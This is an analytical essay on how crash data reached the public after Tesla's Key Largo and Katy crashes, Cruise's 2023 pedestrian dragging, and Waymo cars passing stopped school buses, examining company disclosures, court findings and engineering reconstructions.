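Uber gave investigators its data on the Tempe crash, and the NTSB published enough of it for readers to check the Board's calculations. Most crashes involving driver assistance have no comparable public docket. Outsiders then depend on a log that the manufacturer stores, knows how to read and can usually withhold to learn about the software.

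In two Tesla crashes, the car's log changed the account the driver gave police. The driver in the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, blamed himself, but the log showed that the car had detected what it was about to hit. The driver in the June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, said the software was on, but the log showed the accelerator pressed to the floor.

### Key Largo: a driver who admitted fault

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, ran a stop sign at a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into a couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

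Almost immediately after the crash, McGee told the 911 operator "I wasn't looking" and "I dropped my phone", and he told police that he had been using cruise control and had run the stop sign. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) quotes both conversations. Anyone reading them would have correctly blamed a distracted driver, but that explanation was incomplete.

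Corporal David Riso, the Florida Highway Patrol's homicide investigator, tried to get the car's data. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, an accusatory article that quotes the trial transcripts at length, gives his account. A Tesla lawyer told Riso that he didn't need a subpoena and dictated what to put in a request letter instead. Tesla then supplied call logs, other data from the car's infotainment system and a copy of the owner's manual. In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some files and told him they were corrupted.

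Benavides's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. When they asked for the crash data in May 2023, Tesla searched its servers and found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. Tesla said the car had never sent the fuller record, and in May 2024 it told the court it had nothing more to produce. Five years after the crash, the case file still had nothing showing what Autopilot had detected.

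### The collision snapshot

That fuller record is a collision snapshot, a package of files that a Tesla's computer assembles after a serious crash. It includes camera video, messages from the car's internal network and readings from the event data recorder. Tesla can use it to make an augmented video, which overlays the camera footage with the objects the software detected and the path it planned.

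The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the normal procedure. The car compresses the package and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's system indexes it under the Autopilot computer's identification number, unpacks it, and stores the files across its servers under a second number that identifies the trip. Staff can search for a crash by either number.

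McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes, and Tesla's server acknowledged receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, as is standard in Teslas. Unlinking a file generally removes the entry a computer uses to find it but leaves the contents in place until new data overwrites them. The snapshot was therefore still on the memory chip, but switching the computer on risked starting a software update that would destroy it.

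The technician at the service centre swore that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation, that Tesla later withdrew that testimony because the unit had transmitted data on the day of the visit.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what data it held. The plaintiffs had already hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking such units apart, and he objected strongly. The two sides eventually agreed to let him work from an exact copy of the chip's contents. That October, he found the snapshot within minutes of starting, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it in 2019. Over the next few days he made the augmented video that the jury later saw. Alan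 Moore, a forensic engineer, explained the data at trial.

### What the car had detected

Before the collision, the car detected a stop sign, the stop line, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. It gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Tesla did not dispute any of this.

The sources give distances for some of these events and times for others. The table puts them on one scale by assuming that the car held a steady 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second.

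| Event | Distance from impact | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection visible to a driver watching the road | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 feet | 3.9 seconds |
| Augmented video marks a vehicle | About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot aborts and shows a visual alert | About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| Augmented video marks a pedestrian | About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

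Much of the argument about what Tesla could have done depends on which detection one uses. At a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 62 mph needs about 180 feet to stop. If the software had braked fully at 170 feet, the car would have hit the Tahoe at about 15 mph. If it had only sounded a warning at that point, a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react would still have hit the Tahoe at about 56 mph. A warning at 350 feet would have given the same driver just enough room to stop. A driver searching the floor for a phone would probably need longer to react, and with a two-second reaction the car would have hit the Tahoe at about 16 mph.

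The claim that Autopilot should have warned McGee depends heavily on the radar distance figure, which comes from the plaintiffs' sanctions motion, while the claim that it should have braked depends on that figure much less.

The log also shows that McGee pushed the car past Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that type of road by pressing the accelerator. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. He told police that he hit the brakes the minute he sat up, but the car recorded no braking before the impact.

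The court's summary judgment order states that McGee got no further alert after the message about braking, but also that Autopilot showed him a visual alert when it aborted. Both statements come from the parties' lists of undisputed facts. The alert came too late to matter much, but a reader who saw only one of these passages would get the sequence wrong.

### Why the car did not brake

Tesla's explanation is that its emergency braking in 2019 responded only to objects in the car's lane, and that the Tahoe was parked off the road. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) also argued that no existing car would have stopped while its driver was "telling it to 'go'". It cited tests in which none of the most advanced 2019 vehicles could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed.

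The lane argument is weaker than it sounds. Anything straight ahead was out of lane only because Card Sound Road ended at the intersection. The augmented video shows the software planning a path directly through the Tahoe.

The accelerator argument is harder to assess. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the driver presses the pedal by up to 20%, and that McGee never pressed it further. They disagreed about whether pressing it had switched off the software's speed control and emergency braking. The snapshot cannot settle that, because it shows that the brakes were not applied but not which line of code prevented it. The car also recorded no reason for Autopilot's abort, and Moore never concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on. Tesla's engineers could test the pedal's effect by running the 2019 software on the recorded data with the pedal input removed.

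Moore put more weight on a flag in the car's map data that marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. According to Electrek, Moore testified that the car neither disengaged Autopilot nor warned McGee in response to the flag. The software therefore had information it could have used to prevent Autopilot's use on that road. This does not show a malfunction, since the flag may have been meant to impose the 45 mph limit. Tesla's manual reserved Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it elsewhere, and vehicle logs do not record the reasons for that decision.

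### Why the driver did not look up

McGee's car had also recorded how he used Autopilot. If a driver ignored three warnings to keep hands on the wheel, the car imposed a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until the driver put the car in park. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue, within two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

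The plaintiffs used this record to argue that a week's suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. Judge Beth Bloom found Tesla's argument persuasive but let the jury hear Moore's opinion. She reasoned that McGee would either have behaved better to avoid suspensions or have been suspended more often, and noted that Tesla had since introduced a suspension policy of this kind.

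That is a good argument for the policy, but it is weaker evidence that a suspension would have prevented this crash. McGee would have been driving without Autopilot, and he could still have dropped his phone. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, conceded that it would be "speculative" to say he would not have been using his phone. Moore conceded that other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

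Bloom also found it reasonable to infer from the strikeouts that McGee was more distracted with Autopilot on than off. But Autopilot itself issues the hands-on-wheel warnings, and he used it for 84 to 91% of his driving time. The log therefore has no comparable measure of how distracted he was with Autopilot off.

It is also unclear what McGee believed. He testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, and also that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. Cummings theorized that McGee felt free to reach for the phone because he trusted the car to compensate for his inattention, but McGee never said so.

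### Lost or hidden

Tesla admits that it had the snapshot all along. It says staff searched the index by both identification numbers, found nothing and reasonably concluded that the car had never sent the package. Its trial lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He also told jurors that Tesla would never have thought of hiding the data, because it proved that McGee had time to react.

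The plaintiffs believe that Tesla acted deliberately, and they have some evidence. The lawyer dictated the police request, the technician's sworn account was wrong, and a Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla later found the file on its servers, which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony. Someone may have removed the index entries and left the files, which would also explain why both searches failed, but no public source establishes this.

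Bloom declined to find that Tesla had wilfully withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She instead described a "negligent failure to timely locate and produce evidence" and ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering and testing the data. Her finding doesn't prove Tesla's account, because she applied what she called an exceptionally high standard for bad faith, and evidence that falls short of that standard can still justify considerable suspicion.

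Electrek presents the episode as a proven cover-up and never mentions Bloom's finding. It also dates Tesla's admission to May 2025, though her order of 14 April had already recorded it.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to The Sun. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

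In February 2026, Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The case was pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed a brief supporting Tesla, asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

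The 33% is a share of fault, which jurors assign so that a court can work out who pays. It can't measure how far Autopilot caused the crash, though later writers are likely to cite it that way. Shares of fault add up to 100%, but causes do not divide like that. As in Tempe, either an attentive driver or software that braked in time would have prevented the death, and no experiment could show that one was twice as much of a cause as the other.

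To hold Tesla liable, the jury had to accept that some defect contributed to the crash, but the percentage does not show which one. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, monitored drivers better, braked for obstacles outside the lane and given better warnings. These are four separate counterfactual claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

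The jury also heard a great deal about the missing snapshot, which Tesla called a "sideshow" in its motion. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict. Tesla's handling of the file could easily have affected how much blame jurors thought the company deserved, even though it came after the crash and could not have contributed to it.

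### Katy: a driver who said the software was on

At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a T-intersection in Katy, crossed a lawn and broke through the front wall of a brick house. Martha Avila, who was 76, died. The driver had minor injuries.

The driver in the Katy crash told sheriff's deputies that a driver assistance system had been on, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he also said he had passed out while using Autopilot. For a few days, the public account was that the Tesla had driven itself into the house.

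Tesla replied within four days. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its self-driving work, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to 100%, that the car had reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the crash.

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), followed on 15 July. It states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced driver assistance system. Data recovered from the car showed that he had overridden the system before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at over 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

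The driver's statement that the software was on was therefore true, but it left out the most important fact. Press accounts tended to oversimplify this. The Next Web wrote that the NTSB had found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash, but the NTSB had not determined a probable cause and described its information as preliminary. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) was more careful, saying that the pedal data suggested the software was not at fault.

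NHTSA is running its own special crash investigation. By the Associated Press's count, it is one of 46 the agency has opened into Tesla's driver assistance and self-driving systems in the past decade. Covering Katy News reports that prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published anything. A Transport Topics headline reports a lawsuit against Tesla.

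### What a pedal reading can show

The pedal reading rules out the simplest version of the first account, in which the software set the car's speed to 70 mph on a residential street. It also makes a momentary slip of the foot unlikely, because reaching 73 mph would have taken nearly four seconds and about 90 metres if the car started at the speed limit and accelerated at 5 metres per second squared, which is brisk but ordinary for an electric car. The preliminary report doesn't include how long the pedal was down, but the log should.

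The driver may have lost consciousness with his foot on the accelerator, as he told police, or mistaken it for the brake, or sped up on purpose. The pedal stayed down after the crash, which is compatible with all three explanations. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), police reported that he was not drunk. His phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which suggests that he was impatient with the software's cautious driving but does not show what he was doing that evening. Medical records would help distinguish between the explanations, as would steering and brake inputs from the final seconds, because an unconscious driver does not steer.

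The public record also contains very little about the software. The NTSB has not said whether the software detected the end of the road, issued a warning or kept steering while the pedal was down. At Key Largo, Autosteer kept steering while McGee pressed the accelerator, as Tesla had designed it to. If the same was true in Katy, investigators could reasonably ask whether a car that can detect the end of a street should obey a fully pressed accelerator there. Tesla said in the Key Largo case that the driver must have the final say. That is a defensible design judgment, but the log cannot show whether it is right.

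### The manufacturer's control of the logs

Covering Katy News was only partly right to write that the NTSB had "independently confirmed" Tesla's account. The NTSB's account and Tesla's both rest on electronic data from the same car, Tesla is a party to the investigation, and the NTSB does not say who decoded the data. If the two readings come from one log, their agreement shows that Tesla reported the log honestly, but it doesn't show that the log is correct. Security camera footage is a better check because it shows the car's path and gives some indication of its speed without relying on Tesla's software.

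Elluswamy's post also resembles the press statement that led to Tesla losing its party status in the Mountain View investigation in 2018. This time, the NTSB listed Tesla as a party more than three weeks after the post. If the company had not yet signed the party agreement when he posted, the rule against public comment did not apply.

Tesla published the pedal reading from Katy within days, while the Key Largo snapshot took five and a half years to come out, and the plaintiffs had to extract it themselves. The two crashes show that the company can choose a few figures from a log and publish them before anyone outside can see the rest. The figures Elluswamy chose were accurate, as far as anyone can tell, and all of them concerned the driver. Two crashes are too few to show that Tesla releases logs when they help its case, and Tesla insists that the Key Largo data helped it as well.

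The Key Largo crash also shows that an outsider can infer little when a manufacturer says it has no data. Tesla's statement meant that two searches of an index had failed. Neither the police nor, at first, the court could tell whether the searches had failed or the crash had left no record.

The public learned about the snapshot only because the plaintiffs went to trial. They told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement. In 2026 Tesla settled with another family over a fatal 2023 crash that had led to a federal defect investigation of Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). It also settled a suit over a 2023 Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck, according to Lambert's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (2026).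 Any logs those plaintiffs obtained may never become public.

Court orders do not always produce records quickly either. In a separate Florida case, a state judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had shown "deliberate disregard" for discovery orders issued in 2023, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla did not hand over 123,000 pages of test documents, photographs and videos until July 2025, days before the sanctions hearing. This finding is harsher than Bloom's and concerns different records. It makes an innocent explanation for Key Largo somewhat harder to accept but does not disprove it.

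The method used in Key Largo may no longer work. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls on crash data, and that he could not extract the snapshot from a car that crashed today. If he is right, plaintiffs in the next such case will have to rely on Tesla to search its own servers.

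## Cruise's 2023 pedestrian dragging: a company-commissioned report with redactions

Tesla's crash data reached the public in pieces, through a lawsuit and a social media post. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), instead published a law firm's investigation of its conduct and an engineering firm's analysis of its car within four months of its worst accident. But Cruise had hired both firms, and it blacked out much of the engineering analysis.

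### Two collisions and a dragging

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car with no passengers was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. On the far side of the intersection, a pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's.

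The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph without braking, and she tumbled over it into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. It then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

### What Cruise told the press and regulators

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a video that proved them wrong, and its executives spent the night trying to correct them. Staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", apparently without knowing that this was false.

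At 3:45 a.m. an engineer, Matt Wood, told colleagues that the car had moved again with the woman under it. Senior leaders discussed this at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to change the company's public statement. Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, along with a video that left out the dragging.

Cruise planned to play regulators a 45-second video that showed the full incident, then wait for their questions. Before the meeting with NHTSA, a company lawyer called the car's second movement, when it dragged the pedestrian, the "biggest issue candidly". During the meeting, Wood's internet connection failed before the video reached that point, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. An hour later, it filed a written crash report that left out the dragging.

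Accounts of the meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still conflict. Most of the Cruise staff who attended remembered playing the full video, while the DMV said the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive.

The video played without trouble at only one meeting that day, with San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman under it, and Cruise said yes. A city politician soon told Forbes about the dragging, and Forbes published the allegation on 6 October. NHTSA staff also noticed the dragging in the file Cruise had sent. The DMV learned of it from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

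### Who commissioned the reports, and what they covered

Nearly all of this detail comes from the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise (2024) filed it with a state regulator in January, with the engineering firm Exponent's analysis attached. Quinn Emanuel says its joint clients were Cruise, Cruise's holding company and GM.

Cruise asked the law firm to establish what the company had told government officials, and the firm also examined Cruise's statements to the press. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It interviewed no regulators, so its finding that Cruise probably did play the full video for the DMV relies on Cruise's own staff and records.

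Exponent looked for the technical causes of this one crash. Its engineers inspected the car, questioned Cruise's engineers and went through the recorded data frame by frame. They depended on Cruise for that data and warned that they could not guarantee it was complete. They also wrote that they did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

Neither firm assessed Cruise's safety engineering. Quinn Emanuel left the subject to people with technical expertise. Exponent had that expertise, but put Cruise's "overall safety systems, culture, and technology" outside its scope. The public therefore got detailed accounts of who said what on 3 October and what the car did, but no account of how Cruise had decided the car was ready to drive without a human.

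### Koopman's merged timeline

The safety researcher Philip Koopman tried to fill part of that gap using only the two published documents. His *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) combines their timelines and graphs into one sequence. The table lists the main events, with times measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
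| −7.9 | Pedestrian steps into the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves that lane | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 |
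| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again | up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Neither firm had drawn attention to the first two rows. The car more than doubled its speed in the 2.6 seconds that a pedestrian was walking across its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

Koopman argues that this may have broken California's traffic law, which he says requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. But the passage he quotes requires a driver to reduce speed "or take any other action" necessary to keep the pedestrian safe, and Cruise could argue that a correct prediction met that standard.

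The safety argument is stronger than the legal one. Based on the published speeds, if the car had stayed at 5.5 mph until the pedestrian left its lane and then accelerated as it did, it would have been about 21 metres from the point of impact when she landed in front of it, instead of 6.6. Even with its actual half-second delay before braking, it would have stopped well short of her.

### Whether the car could have stopped

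Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting the woman if its software had commanded full braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane. Koopman's conclusion that stopping in time was physically possible is therefore true only for a car that responded instantly.

A slightly slower response would still have slowed the car before impact. Exponent did not calculate by how much, but it gives a braking time of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds from about that speed. From this we can estimate that the car would have hit her at roughly 11 mph if the software had needed 0.2 seconds to respond. It actually took about half a second, and braking had slowed the car by only 0.5 mph by the time of impact.

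The car also had an earlier warning, because its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her. Software that treated that collision as a reason to brake would have had 2.1 seconds to respond before the deadline. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is puzzling because by its own figures the car had plenty of time. In a blog post announcing the reports, Cruise left out the "may" and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

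Exponent's comparison with human drivers has a similar weakness. It allowed a driver two to three seconds to react to the Nissan's collision and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It seems to have added those times and compared the total with the 2.9 seconds available. Like the NTSB's calculation for the Tempe crash, this overlooks that a car covers less ground while braking than it would at a constant speed. Braking could begin as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, so a driver who reacted within 2.1 seconds would have stopped in time. Most of Exponent's range is slower than that, so its conclusion still holds, but a quick driver had a real chance of avoiding her.

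Koopman also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, using a superhuman driver when the car accelerates towards a pedestrian based on a prediction, but an ordinary human driver when the car fails to brake in time.

### Why the car moved again

The dragging had a separate cause, on which the two analyses mostly agree. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated which side of the car had been hit, using the object's tracked position just before impact. At that point the woman was so close that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The rule for a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane, whereas after a frontal impact the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put.

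The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. Exponent calls the misreading of the impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. The reason for this distinction is unclear, since correcting either error would apparently have kept the car where it was.

Koopman gives more weight to the rule itself. The car set off again about 0.05 seconds after it stopped, before anyone in Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona could have intervened. He argues that because map errors and misjudged impacts are bound to happen, a car that may have hit a person should wait for a human to look. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects this criticism encouraged the company to clear the road quickly, though neither document confirms that.

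The car stopped after 20 feet only because the pedestrian's body was interfering with a wheel, which the software classified as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Comparing the documents also revealed careful wording in the report. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise "employee" knew of the dragging on the night of the crash, apart from what a contractor's photographs showed. Koopman points out that the remote assistance staff were contractors too. According to an internal interviewer's notes, one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. The law firm learned of the two only after Cruise had laid off a quarter of its workforce. One then declined an interview and the other never replied. All of this is in the report, but mostly in a footnote, so a reader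 who skips to the conclusions could easily think that nobody working for Cruise had known.

Koopman acknowledges that his reanalysis is limited because it assumes that nothing under the redactions contradicts the visible text. He also advises readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light. His timeline is reliable as long as Cruise gave Exponent accurate data. His explanations of why the software behaved as it did are less reliable, because most of the redactions cover that subject.

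### Two "but for" claims

Quinn Emanuel wrote at the end of its report that the accident "would never have occurred but for a human hit-and-run driver", but immediately added that this was only part of the story. Koopman calls the claim narrowly true. The Cruise car also would not have hit the woman but for its speed and late braking. Both claims can be true because an event can depend on many conditions, and removing any one of them would have prevented it.

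They support different accounts of the cause partly because they concern different events. The law firm's term "October 2 Accident" covers the Nissan's collision, the Cruise car's collision and the dragging. None of these would have happened without the Nissan's driver, so anyone who wants a single cause for the whole sequence will choose that driver. The Cruise car had no part in the Nissan's collision, but it could have avoided its own, and the dragging happened because it followed its own rules. The Nissan explains very little about why a woman who was already lying under a stationary car was then dragged along the road.

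Which causes matter also depends on the reader's purpose. San Francisco police had to assign fault and found the Nissan's driver "most at fault". A robotaxi company cannot make other people drive better, so the causes useful to its engineers are the ones in its own software.

But a change isn't necessarily worth making just because it would have prevented this collision. If the Cruise car had left the traffic light three seconds later, it would also have missed her, and nobody thinks robotaxis should wait at green lights. Slowing near pedestrians is justified only if it prevents harm in many other situations. Koopman argues that it does, on the general ground that a slower car has more time to deal with surprises. Measuring the benefit would require Cruise's records of all the other times its cars accelerated towards people in crosswalks, including the times when nothing happened.

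### Smith's criticisms, and how much Cruise disclosed

In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that the law firm quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but reports nothing of GM's, although GM was also its client. GM plainly had some influence, since Cruise first told NHTSA about the dragging in a written crash report on 3 November, after GM urged it to. The law firm's report does not name anyone at GM who was involved or quote what they said.

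Smith also objects to the redactions in Exponent's analysis, which cover whole paragraphs, figures and even acronyms. One redaction hides how many exterior camera views the car could record. Smith accepts that competitors would like to see some of the hidden material, but thinks a company accused of concealment should have published it anyway.

The camera example is well chosen because it is hard to imagine how publishing the number could cause harm. Some of the other redactions probably protect real trade secrets, which is also the reason companies give for redacting parts of their federal crash reports.

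Even so, Cruise disclosed far more than companies usually do. The published report reproduces internal messages and names the executives who made the worst decisions. It includes evidence against its own conclusion that nobody set out to mislead regulators, such as a second-hand account of an employee saying "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. Cruise also gave up legal privilege over a month of its in-house lawyers' communications about the accident and its response to regulators. After the Key Largo crash, outsiders got much less information from Tesla, and they needed a lawsuit and a hacker to get it. Developers of AI models also publish investigations of themselves, but few outsiders would expect these to include the staff's private messages.

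However, Cruise was not entirely free to keep the report to itself. Nearly two weeks before the report's release, a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi rides, had ordered Cruise to file the law firm's report by 30 January. The letter announcing the release attributes it to the board's decision to act "in full transparency".

Cruise was also frank about what its managers had said but guarded about its software and its owner, GM. Many of those managers had already left, while Cruise still hoped to put the software back on the road. Its waiver of privilege expressly excluded communications with GM, outside law firms and consultants. Smith's two complaints therefore concern the subjects on which disclosure would have harmed Cruise most, and they remain valid despite everything else Cruise released.

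### Penalties, and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over the two crash reports that had left out the dragging. It had also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details about the crash or its software's role to four of them. Those crashes were minor, but the corrections suggest that the October 2023 omission was not entirely isolated.

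Two months later Cruise settled a criminal charge. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, the company admitted providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of supervision. Prosecutors would then drop the case if Cruise had complied. Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings of its internal investigation.

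The admission seems to contradict Quinn Emanuel, which had written that the evidence so far did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The facts hardly changed in between. The prosecutors' account also includes the failed video, the full copy sent the same day and the written report that omitted the dragging. The law firm had blamed the omission on poor supervision of the paralegal who drafted the report, although, as Koopman noticed, the firm also reproduced messages in which two senior staff approved the draft. The settlement does not prove what anyone was thinking, since a company may admit to a charge because a trial would be worse, but it shows that a finding of "no intent" by a company's own lawyers is weak evidence, even when they publish the facts behind it.

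Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000 in January 2024, and the commission settled for $112,500 that June. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis and absorbed the company into its own driver-assistance work.

### What the redactions hide about prediction

Before the dragging, the car's software failed to predict that the Nissan would hit the pedestrian and that she might end up in the car's lane. Both failures involve the prediction component, a deep learning model that forecast how nearby people and vehicles would move. Exponent describes this model in one full sentence and part of another, and the rest of the passage is blacked out.

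According to the visible text, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian became "consistent with a potential collision", but the car did not consider one when planning its route. This could mean that the model forecast the collision and the planning software had no rule for using the forecast. Alternatively, the model may have forecast each path separately, with no way to represent what happens when two paths meet. Engineers could fix the first problem by writing a rule, but the second would probably require a different model and new training data. Koopman leans towards the second explanation, qualifying it with "apparently".

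Another redaction covers the direction in which the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her. The software had earlier classed her as standing still, but now estimated her speed at 2.6 mph. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that she might have been turning back towards the kerb, which would have taken her across the Cruise car's lane. If so, the car had a reason to slow down regardless of the Nissan, and its forecast that she would stay out of its lane was already doubtful. A visible arrow on a diagram would show whether she was turning back.

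The public record contains almost nothing about how Cruise trained its software. The same paper infers that the training did not include images of legs sticking out from under a car, because a side camera showed the woman's legs throughout and the software never classified them. That is a reasonable guess, but Exponent reports that the system did briefly detect the legs, so the failure may have come later, in the software that decides which detections to keep. The training set would show whether such images were missing, and retraining with them added would show whether they made a difference to the result.

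In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and told NHTSA that an update would have kept the car stationary after its first stop. The defect it reported concerned only what a car does after a collision, so the recall doesn't show whether Cruise ever changed the prediction model or thought it needed to.

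## Waymo cars passing stopped school buses: who noticed, and which cause was named

In 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began driving past stopped school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended. NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes, and none of the Waymo cars hit anyone, so the order didn't bring these events into the record. Cruise had redacted details of an accident that was already public, but here outsiders did not know how often the cars were passing buses.

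### How the violations became public

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), gives "Media Reports" as the reason for the investigation and lists one known incident. In Atlanta on 22 September, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued down the left side past the extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other incidents.

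Austin's school district already had video of the violations. In 2024 it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras caught Waymo cars passing stopped buses 19 times between 19 August and 14 November 2025. In one video, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district described the violations in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), and demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-run hours, but Waymo refused.

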